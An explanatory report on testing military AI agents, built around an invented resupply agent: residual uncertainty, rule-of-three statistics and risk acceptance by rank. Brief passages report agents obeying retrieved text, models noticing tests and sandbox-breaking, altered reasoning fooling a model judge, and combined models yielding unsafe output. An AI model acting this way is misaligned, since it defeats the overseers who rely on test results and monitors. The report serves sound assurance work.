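# Who Owns the Uncertainty Left After Testing an AI System, and Who May Narrow or Revoke Its Use

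## The decisions at issue and the people who take them

An organisation tests an AI system before putting it into real use, a step that armed forces call fielding. Testing never shows everything the system will do in service, because testers have limited time and money, and the system will meet conditions that they did not choose and some that nobody foresaw. Residual uncertainty is what remains unknown about the system's behaviour after all practicable testing. Somebody has to decide whether to use the system despite this uncertainty, and somebody may later have to decide whether to narrow or end its use.

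Armed forces now face these decisions with AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and planning software and often retaining memory between tasks. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. In its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department promises rigorous testing and oversight, as well as delivery on "aggressive timelines". Smaller agents are far more numerous. On GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, staff deployed hundreds of thousands of them in the first six months, according to its Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026). A defence intelligence official quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI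 tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) said that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge.

### A resupply agent

In an invented example, a military headquarters wants an AI agent to draft resupply plans. Each plan sets out which units receive how much fuel, water, ammunition and spare parts, by what transport and by when. The agent reads stock levels, maintenance records and transport schedules, and keeps notes on its earlier plans. A logistics officer reads every draft and releases or rejects it. Testers have run the agent on 600 planning problems and found no serious error, meaning no plan that would have left a unit without something it needed to fight or to keep its people alive. The agent will draft 40 plans a day in service, so after 15 days it will have drafted as many plans in service as in testing.

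The example is close to work already under way. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing Manifest, a logistics platform made by Tagup. To find out whether a deployed unit has what it needs, a Marine planner must now query several databases and build a spreadsheet from the results, and gathering the data can take days. The command wants to see whether Manifest can use the same data to produce competing courses of action within hours, each with its effects on readiness, cost and operational risk.

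*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical agents that are more independent. One tracks units across a whole theatre, and it queries logistics feeds and proposes new assignments without being asked. In another scenario, a planning agent asks a second agent to model supplies, then builds the answer into its own plan. A headquarters that began with the modest resupply agent could reach either arrangement by adding one tool at a time.

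### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Richard and colleagues distinguish three activities that come between building an agent and putting it to work: testing, evaluation and the decision to field it. Everyday speech tends to run them together. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, in this case the 600 runs and their records. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. For the resupply agent, somebody had to decide what counts as a serious error, whether a plan built on two-day-old stock figures passes, and whether the 600 problems resemble those the headquarters will set. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and time. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, which oversees testing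 during development in the US, likewise describes such testing as one perspective on a system, a source of information for independent evaluations and for decisions about risk.

The same 600 runs can therefore support opposite decisions. A headquarters with a full planning staff and a quiet theatre may reasonably wait for another thousand runs, while one that has lost half its planners and has ships at sea may reasonably go ahead. Neither has misread the test report, because the report does not establish whether to field the system. A tester who writes "no serious error in 600 runs" has not recommended fielding, though a busy reader can easily take the sentence that way.

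The separation also means that the person who decides relies on other people's reading of the evidence. Richard and colleagues see that reading as the weak point. They divide the case for trusting a system into three parts: claims about what must hold, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from a test supports a claim about the system in the field. With agents, they contend, the argument fails first, because an agent that keeps a memory differs from the agent that testers examined a few weeks earlier, even if nobody has changed its software. They infer this from the properties of agents and of test methods, and they acknowledge that it is not based on a trial in a headquarters. But the mechanism is clear enough in the example, where the agent's notes grow by 40 plans a day. They conclude that the decision to field an agent becomes "a continuing act", which somebody has to keep making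 while the agent works.

### Approval and the acts that can follow it

The decision to field a system is an approval for people to use it within a stated operating scope, which is the set of tasks, places, times, tools and degree of independence that the approval covers. For example, the resupply agent might be allowed to draft plans for fuel, water, ammunition and spare parts for units in one theatre for six months. It could read the stock, maintenance and transport databases but would have no access to the system that sends orders, and an officer would have to release every plan.

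Approval often comes with risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed despite a stated risk. Suppose that in some test runs the agent relied on old stock figures, though never badly enough to leave a unit short. The developers add a check that rejects old figures, and the officer's review may catch others, but some will still get past both. The risk that remains, once somebody has identified and rated it, is the residual risk, and a person with the authority to accept it signs for it. The residual uncertainty is wider, since it also includes how the agent will plan when its memory holds four months of earlier work, and any faults that nobody has thought to look for.

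The international risk vocabulary, ISO 31073, draws this line less sharply. *Risk Management* (2022), the identical Indian edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment and notes that it "can contain unidentified risk". The looser wording matters when something goes wrong. A signature under a list of rated hazards plainly covers those hazards, but the signatory and the institution may turn out to have had different understandings of whether it also covers a fault missing from the list.

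Institutions also differ on whether approving a system and accepting its risk are one act. In US federal information security, they are. Under control CA-6, which ATO Pathways reproduces, a senior official decides to let a system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" of its doing so. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that official is the chief information officer, and the stated purpose of the step is organisational accountability. Older US Air Force rules for aircraft, as the consultancy Dayton Aerospace describes them, separated the two. The programme manager first had to document the acceptance of each safety hazard, and a separate airworthiness authority then approved the aircraft as a whole for flight. Requiring two signatures adds a second reviewer but makes it less clear whom to ask, and each signatory can assume the other has dealt with the hard part.

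An approval need not stay as it began. Say that in its third week the resupply agent drafts a plan that would send a battalion ammunition of the wrong calibre, and the officer catches it. Four acts are then possible, now or later:

- To **narrow** is to remove part of the operating scope while the rest stays in use. The agent stops planning ammunition and carries on with fuel, water and spare parts.
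- To **suspend** is to halt use for a time while the approval itself stands. All drafting stops for ten days while the developers trace the fault.
- To **revoke** is to end the approval. If the headquarters wants the agent back, somebody must look at the evidence afresh and sign a new one.
- To **restore** is to give back scope that somebody narrowed or suspended. The agent plans ammunition again after the repair.

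Stop authority is the recognised power to do any of the first three. The officer does not need it to reject the faulty plan, because the rejection affects only that draft. The agent produces another within the hour under the same approval. Public assurances about human control often concern this smaller power. The Department of War's promise that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision" under Agent Network refers to decisions about targets. The department's announcement does not name anyone who could withdraw Agent Network from a command.

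### The people involved

Eight parties have a hand in the resupply agent. Each sees a different part of it, and each has something different at stake.

| Party | Part in the example | Knows best | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Provides the AI model inside the agent and updates it | The model's training, its faults at other customers, coming changes | The contract, its reputation, its trade secrets |
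| Developer | Builds the agent around the model: tools, memory, instructions | How the parts fit together and where the shortcuts are | Credit for the work, and the time a repair would take |
| Tester | Runs the 600 planning problems | What the agent did, and what nobody tried | Credibility, if a fault surfaces that the tests missed |
| Programme manager | Delivers the agent on time and within budget | Costs, deadlines, contract terms, open faults | The schedule, the money, perhaps the programme |
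| Approving official | Signs the approval | The summarised evidence and the competing needs | Their position if the agent does harm; blame for delay if they refuse |
| Commander | Relies on the plans to supply the force | The mission, and what a failed delivery would do to it | The mission and the lives of subordinates |
| Operator | Reads, corrects and releases the drafts | How the drafts look from day to day | Time, and blame for a bad plan they released |
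| Independent safety body | Reviews the agent from outside the programme and the command | Similar failures elsewhere | Its standing, if it raises a false alarm or misses a real one |

Knowledge of the system and exposure to its failures fall to different people. The operator will probably be the first to notice that the drafts are getting worse, and the supplier knows that a new version of the model will arrive next month. The approving official learns of neither unless someone tells them. The units at the end of the supply line have the most to lose from a bad plan, but only their commander appears in the table.

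One person may fill several of these roles. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that lets any of its three million personnel build an agent without writing code and share it with a team "for immediate deployment". The advertised uses range from logistics to strategy. A supply sergeant who builds a small resupply agent this way is its developer and its operator, and quite possibly its only tester. Such an agent may have no programme manager, and it may be unclear who approved it.

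A company's financial interest can also affect what it reports about its system. Tagup told Defense One that its platform had cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25 percent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". The company is well placed to know the figures, but it also benefits from publishing good ones. An approving official who has to judge readiness across the Pacific needs an evaluation from someone without a contract at stake.

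Some defence ministries have only begun the work of filling these roles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires defence organisations to work with the Responsible AI Senior Officers they nominate to promote responsible development and use. But its cover note leaves the organisations to determine "the right accountabilities and responsibilities", and describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet.

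### Owning a risk and holding the power to act on it

A risk owner is the named person who answers for a risk for as long as it lasts. ISO 31073 defines the risk owner more strictly, as someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. The standard lists deciding not to start or continue the activity that gives rise to a risk as one way of treating it. Under the ISO definition, an official who must answer for the resupply agent but cannot halt it owns the risk only in part.

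Organisations routinely separate responsibility for the risk from the power to restrict or stop a system's use, often without meaning to. In the example, the approving official works in the capital and answers for the risk. But the commander can order the staff to stop using the agent, the operator can quietly go back to the spreadsheet, and the supplier can withdraw the model or replace it overnight with one that behaves differently. All three can act immediately without having signed anything, and the official who signed the approval may be the last to hear of it. The separation can also happen over time. An official who accepted the risk of old stock figures in January may hold another post by June, leaving a successor with the power to act on a risk they never accepted.

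Australia's rules address both gaps. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an Accountable Officer for every AI capability at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the technology's risks and limitations. If a new officer takes over when the capability passes from purchase into service, the previous officer must first explain those risks, and the department must record the handover. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, but they remain accountable.

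That last rule is sensible because somebody close to the work can act in minutes, and a senior officer stays responsible for a task after delegating it. It also permanently separates responsibility from the power to stop, since the senior officer answers for how well and how soon another person uses that power. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Washington Technology that the danger lies in a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". He lists the leash and the owner separately, and an agent can have either one without the other.

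Any fielded system therefore needs separate answers to two questions: who is accountable for what remains unknown about it, and who may narrow, suspend or revoke its use. The Australian policy addresses the first by requiring a named officer and written records. It also makes that officer responsible for choosing a suitable form of human control and for monitoring harm, but does not specify who may suspend the technology's use or revoke its approval.

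## What testing cannot settle

According to the test report given to the approving official, testers found no serious error in 600 runs of the resupply agent. The official can use elementary statistics to calculate from that result a limit on how often the agent might fail in service, provided that several conditions hold. All of those conditions are harder to meet with AI agents.

### What 600 clean runs rule out

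Let p be the probability that the agent makes a serious error on any one planning problem. It avoids an error with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the next, the agent gets through n of them without a serious error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate would make a long clean record unlikely, so statisticians conventionally set aside any value of p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value that survives solves the equation

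(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure, is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

For the resupply agent, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 40 plans a day, that rate would produce one serious error every five days. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were 0.5%, about one test of this size in twenty would still find no serious errors, so a headquarters that relies on the test record alone cannot rule out that rate. An official who wants 99% confidence must replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound to about one serious error every three days.

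Lowering the bound takes many more runs. The agent will draft about 7,300 plans during its six-month approval. To show that it can be expected to make no more than one serious error in that time, testers would need about 22,000 clean runs, more than 36 times the number they carried out.

The bound is also weaker for any single part of the work. If only 60 of the 600 problems involved ammunition, the bound for ammunition plans is 3/60, or 5%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, sets its number of runs by this reasoning. It estimates that supporting a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of cases will take a few hundred runs under each combination of conditions.

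Medical researchers use the rule to put an upper limit on the possible rate of a side effect that nobody saw in a trial, and they have discussed it since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that readers of such a result should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same caution applies to the agent. Testers detected no serious error in the 600 runs, but they could have missed one. For example, a tester who checks only that each unit receives enough fuel will pass a plan that sends the fuel over a bridge too weak for the trucks.

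### The same calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. The US had recorded 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, which is harder than showing that it is below a given limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

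The difficulty is that deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles of driving could be enough to demonstrate safety in terms of injuries and crashes, which are far more common. For deaths, they concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before selling the cars, and that "uncertainty will persist" even with better methods.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, but it accumulated those miles while carrying passengers, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports. By the company's own comparison, its cars have had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. It still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*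 (2016) had warned that nobody might be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were on the road. The decision to deploy a system therefore comes before most of the evidence about its rare and serious failures.

### The conditions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that conditions in use resemble those in the test, and that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends the car calculation under these assumptions. He says its conclusion is right if the system and its use don't change and accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

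That last qualification can help the testers. If the developers add a hard rule that rejects any plan pairing a weapon with the wrong calibre of ammunition, and engineers can verify the rule, they have dealt with one kind of error without any extra test runs. The requirement that the system and its use stay the same is harder to meet with an agent.

Suppose the 600 problems are really 30 scenarios with 20 small variations each, and the agent handles every variation of a scenario the same way. The test then contains about 30 independent results. The upper bound on the serious error rate rises to roughly 10%, or four serious errors a day, even though 600 clean runs still appear in the report.

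Memory adds to the problem. If the testers let the agent keep its notes between problems, run 400 depends on what the agent wrote in the first 399. Wiping the notes after each run brings the results closer to independence, but the testers are then testing a different agent from the one the headquarters will use. Richard and colleagues point out that even within a run, each step builds on the one before, so a small early difference can change the whole plan. They add that statistical methods that ignore such connections tend to understate the uncertainty.

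*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much it matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In the tests it studies, testers start the agent at each step of a dangerous task in turn and record whether it gets past that step. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. Those 40 results show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a certain number of attempts in service. That number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed.

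**Conditions in service.** The testers chose the 600 problems and their data, but in service the agent decides which databases to query and how often, so it partly determines its own inputs. Richard and colleagues describe this problem in a system that assembles a picture of ships at sea. The system chooses which sensors to consult based on where it estimates the gaps are, so the completeness of the picture depends on the system being tested. An agent can also treat text it retrieves as an instruction, and checking a record's format will not reveal this.

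Tools and subagents (other agents that take over part of a task) widen the gap between test and service. If the headquarters connects the resupply agent to a weather service, or lets it hand the transport schedule to a subagent, the new arrangement can produce plans that no test run could have produced. The bound given by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues holds only if the agent's chance of success at each step in service, after any history, is no higher than in the test. They call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. They also show that the bound can fail when a hidden cause affects every step at once, even if the average success rate at each step matches the test.

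Developers can also introduce a difference. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass a test that allows no failures. If the resupply agent's developers adjusted its instructions until it solved an earlier set of similar problems, its clean record is partly a result of those adjustments.

**An unchanged system.** After four months in service, the agent will have notes on 4,800 plans. The 600 test runs may all have used a smaller memory. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a shared picture of a naval force's surroundings from one watch to the next. It passes on both sensor reports and its own inferences from earlier reports, and the relieving officer cannot tell which are which. Configuration records still show the same system, so current practice calls for no new tests. Freezing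 the memory would keep the old test results relevant, but it would also remove the continuity that the staff wanted the agent for.

Operating without a serious error provides new evidence, but less than it seems to. After 15 such days, the agent has drafted another 600 plans. The bound would halve to 0.25% if these counted as further runs of the same system under the same conditions. But the system changes as those 600 plans are added to the agent's notes, and the earliest test results become less relevant as new results arrive.

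An opponent may deliberately change the conditions in which an AI system operates. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the Pentagon's AI office, lists deceptive data from an adversary among the threats to a military decision aid. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a clean test record cannot establish an upper limit on later harm if an opponent can hold back until the system is approved and nobody can withdraw that approval.

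Test results are also a weaker guide when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model, from the AI company Anthropic, voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models.

### Eight assumptions in established testing

Richard and colleagues looked for the same kind of weakness across military testing as a whole. They screened 26 documents on the testing, assurance or certification of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from military organisations in the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document described a distinct activity in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. The practices cover eight aspects of performance, including safety,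 security and robustness, at stages from component testing to monitoring in service.

They asked what each method assumes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a description stated or directly implied it, which gave them eight assumptions in four groups. They then compared these with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory and task delegation, and judged that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

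| Group | What established methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack without a screening force |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent selects its sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known before use | Users add tools and subagents after approval |
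| Stability | Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences carry through later steps, and memory links one run to another |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look like a misreading of the commander's intent |
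| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Separate subagents produce sound supply and strike plans that assume different timetables |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | The agent produces proposals faster than officers can examine them |

The last assumption matters greatly for the resupply agent because the officer who reads each draft is its main safeguard. Richard and colleagues identify the weakness but do not assess how to fix it, which would require studies of how people supervise agents. Such studies lay outside the practices they reviewed. They recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why, because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when operators approve out of habit.

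### Claims that testing can still support

For the other three groups, Richard and colleagues replace the broad claim that a system is trustworthy with ten narrower claims and ask what evidence could support each.

Three of the claims concern specification. The first is that the agent can be trusted in a defined role and setting. Makers of automated cars already state the roads, speeds and weather for which they design a vehicle, then test it in scenarios drawn from that range. A headquarters could define the resupply agent's role in a similar way, although an enemy's behaviour is harder to describe in advance than the weather. The second claim is that evaluators can recognise a bad plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final version looks acceptable. Other AI models can help to read the records of those steps, but Richard and colleagues cite a study which found that altering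 an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider model judges better suited to sorting cases for human attention than to certification. The third claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. Such checks work for a rule such as "never draw on the medical reserve" but much less well for "support the main effort".

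The claims about stability follow a change in behaviour from detection to repair:

- **Discrimination** means separating a real change from ordinary variation. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory to learn how much the results normally vary, and monitors then compare behaviour in service with that range.
- **Diagnosis** means finding what caused the change and judging whether it was warranted. Logs show which notes and tools the agent used in drafting a plan, but not which of them altered it. Testers can vary one part of the memory at a time to find out, if somebody labelled each item when the agent stored it, and developers seldom build in such labels.
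- **Correction** means that a repaired fact reaches everything that depends on it. Deleting a false stock figure is little use if the agent has already written three summaries based on it and passed one to a subagent.

The last four claims apply when several agents work together. Testers would have to show how the assembled system departs from what tests of its parts predict, observe what the agents pass to one another, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that arises only in combination. For these claims, Richard and colleagues cite experiments, though none took place in a headquarters. In one, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. In another study, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester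 who compared two such designs over a few runs could easily mistake chance for improvement.

They judge four things recoverable if the methods mature: a bounded role for the agent, judgements of correctness based on its steps, rules that can be enforced while it runs, and a measured range of variation between runs. The first three correspond to the claims about specification, and the fourth is part of discrimination. None of the claims about groups of agents is on the list. A headquarters that wants the strongest available case for its resupply agent therefore has a reason to use a single agent with few tools and a narrow task, even if a team of subagents would plan faster.

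Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps they identify. Published frameworks also contain little about the informal craft of experienced testers, or about practices such as continuous authorisation, in which officials keep reviewing a system after it enters service. The researchers found their dozen or so interviewees through personal relationships. Most importantly, their findings are inferences that are not based on tests of fielded systems. Many of the proposed remedies come from other industries or from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

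Fasano and Silva (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in a separate study of uncrewed submarines, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They find that existing acquisition frameworks suit systems whose behaviour engineers can fully specify and test beforehand. They propose stating what a system must never do as a formal requirement, and enforcing it in a software component separate from the one that plans the mission. Their study is also qualitative, so it adds another informed reading of current practice but does not measure how often that practice fails. The agreement between the studies is a good reason to ask a programme how its tests relate to use in service, but it cannot show that any particular agent is unsafe.

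### Three kinds of remainder

Testing leaves rated risks, known gaps in the evidence, and failures that nobody has imagined. Kapusta and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate known residual risks from risks in the understanding of those risks. They follow the US military's system safety standard in defining risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. Each row of a risk table therefore needs a described mishap, a severity and a probability.

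The resupply agent's use of old stock figures meets all three requirements. Testers saw it happen and can estimate how often a bad figure gets past the automatic check and the reviewing officer. Logisticians can say what a unit would suffer if its fuel arrived a day late. The estimates may be rough, but people can use data to challenge and revise them.

No tester has run the agent with four months of notes in its memory. This is a known gap, and the developers may suspect that the plans will become repetitive or rely on outdated facts. With no runs, every possible error rate is equally consistent with the record, so the statistical upper bound is 100%. An official could enter "high" in the probability column as a precaution, and that may be a sensible policy, but a later reader could mistake the entry for a finding about the agent. It is more useful to state that nobody has tested the agent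 with a large memory, because the headquarters can then decide whether to test that condition next or leave it out of the operating scope.

Nobody can list a failure that nobody has imagined, so examples are available only in hindsight. Suppose that officers spend a month cutting ammunition reserves from the agent's drafts because trucks are scarce. The agent records the cuts as a preference and keeps omitting the reserves after the trucks return. Each draft looks tidy and resembles the last one an officer approved. Before anyone thought of this sequence, it was an unimagined failure. It becomes a known gap once a developer writes it down, and a rated risk if testers reproduce it and measure how often it happens.

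By the rule of three, the 600 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.5% on the combined rate of all serious errors, including ones nobody imagined, provided that testers would have recognised them and that service resembles the test. The bound applies only to the total, so an official cannot divide it among the rows of a risk table. Nor can the official add a row called "everything else" and assign it a severity, because the errors range from a shortage that staff could fix in an hour to a battalion without ammunition. The bound also does not cover failures that depend on a memory, a tool or an opponent absent from the test.

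Richard and colleagues propose to govern what testing cannot reach by giving it an owner and setting a date on which the evidence expires, although they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should prompt a new review. An ordinary risk table provides neither an owner nor an expiry date for the large memory or the unimagined failures, even if an official signs for every row.

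## Written acceptance of risk by rank

Risk tables in US defence programmes follow the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard requires an official to sign for each row of the table, and the graver the risk, the more senior that official must be. Every rated risk therefore has an owner, but the standard does much less to assign owners to risks that nobody has rated.

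### From hazard to signature

The process has eight steps. The programme manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They then identify each hazard, rate its risk, list ways to reduce it, apply the ones they choose and verify that these work. Finally, they have the remaining risk accepted and keep managing it for the rest of the system's life. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm. The programme records every hazard in a tracking system, with its ratings, the measures taken and the signatures.

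In the resupply example, one hazard is the agent's reliance on old stock figures. It could lead to a mishap in which a unit runs out of water in hot weather and soldiers collapse with heatstroke. The standard has four categories of severity:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental harm, or a loss of at least $1 million.
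- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone a day's work, moderate environmental harm, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

Heatstroke can kill, so this hazard is Catastrophic. The analysts then choose a probability level. Measured frequencies are preferable under the standard, but the analysts may rely on verbal descriptions if no frequencies have been measured. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

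| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

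If the logisticians judge that an outdated stock figure is unlikely to cause a death but could, the risk is rated Serious. A hazard that could kill is rated at least Medium unless the designers eliminate it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

The standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk by their effectiveness. The most effective is to choose a design without the hazard, for example by leaving water out of the agent's task. Other design changes rank second, followed by engineered features, such as the automatic check that rejects old figures, and then warnings, such as a label showing the officer how old each figure is. Procedures and training rank last, and the resupply agent's main safeguard, the officer's reading of each draft, is a procedure. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

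Suppose engineers verify the automatic check, and the programme manager wants to rate the hazard as Improbable. Under the standard, that generally means a probability of less than one in a million. If the programme counts probability per plan, it would need about three million clean runs by the rule of three, which would take 205 years at 40 plans a day. No realistic test record could support the rating, so the manager would need an argument from the design showing that the check cannot let an old figure through.

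Before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, an official must accept its risk. In November 2020 the department moved the list of signatories into a new instruction, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020):

- **High** risks go to the component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a military service, or to the executive who does so for the whole department.
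- **Serious** risks go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes.
- **Medium and Low** risks stay with the programme manager.

The Air Force has replaced the middle title, programme executive officer, with portfolio acquisition executive in all 17 of its portfolios, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. An Air Force programme would now take a Serious risk to a portfolio acquisition executive for acceptance.

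The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures. It sets no fixed limit, so the check on risk is the rank of the official who must sign. Having to persuade a senior official gives a programme manager good reason to reduce the risk first, but also a reason to rate it lower. A possible death rated as Occasional goes to the acquisition executive, but if it is rated two rows lower, the manager can accept it alone. Evidence on an AI agent's rare failures is thin, so honest analysts could defend any rating in that range.

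### The user representative

The user representative also takes part in the decision. This is a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use the system, through someone equal in rank to the accepting official. The representative is involved throughout the system's life and must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a presentation from Air Force headquarters, explains that users must concur because they and the maintainers will be exposed to the risk, while the officials who buy the system will not. Concurrence lets users block a risk they find unacceptable. Equal rank matters because a major would find it hard to refuse a general. A representative's agreement is only a recommendation, however, and the accepting official can still decline the risk, as the consultant Karen Gill (2012) explains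 in *MIL-STD-882E*. In a programme that several services share, each service's representative must agree.

It is unclear who counts as the resupply agent's user. Logistics officers use the agent, but a bad plan harms the battalion that runs out of water. The standard defines the user representative differently for tests and for fielding. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk, here the battalion's command. For fielding, it is whichever command the department formally designated to represent users when it set the system's requirements. If a headquarters designated its own logistics staff, it would get consent from people whose workload the agent reduces and who would not run out of water if it failed.

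The process for designating a user representative has also changed. The standard refers to a requirements process called JCIDS, but AFACPO, a site that documents the Air Force's acquisition process, reports that the department has since replaced it. Staff who build a small agent for themselves on a general platform may never enter a formal requirements process, in which case nobody would have designated a user representative.

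### Why the 2012 revision dropped "residual risk"

The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), required programmes to report "residual mishap risk" and have it accepted. People are often exposed to a hazard well before engineers have finished reducing it. Test crews fly aircraft with unfinished safeguards, and units receive equipment that still needs some repairs. The term "residual" fits these cases poorly because it suggests that engineers do all they can before an official signs for the remaining risk.

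Department policy therefore required officials to accept risk before exposure, and Gill says this is why the 2012 revision removed the term. The revision uses three others instead. Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk during a particular event, such as a test or fielding, given the state of the hardware and software at the time. One hazard may need several acceptances over the years. At fielding, officials accept the current risk, which may be well above the target if some measures are not yet in place or verified.

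The change prevents an official from accepting risk on the basis of a safeguard that is only planned. If the resupply agent enters service a month before its automatic check is ready, the official must accept the risk of running it without the check. Gill adds that an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. By that reasoning, a signature for an agent with an empty memory may not cover the same agent after it has accumulated four months of memory.

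### Software without a failure probability

The standard treats software differently because, in its words, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Software is usually specific to one application, so there are no historical failure rates to use. Programmes instead combine severity with the software's degree of control into an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly they must examine the software. The table applies this method to versions of the resupply agent whose errors could cause a death.

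| Control category | Version of the resupply agent | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody can reliably intervene in time | Dispatches driverless supply trucks that nobody can recall | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | Dispatches the trucks after a delay in which separate software can cancel the order | 1 | As above |
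| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: somebody must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist | Drafts plans that pass through several separate checks before an officer releases them | 2 | As above, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but no operator has to act to prevent a mishap | Summarises last month's fuel consumption for planners | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
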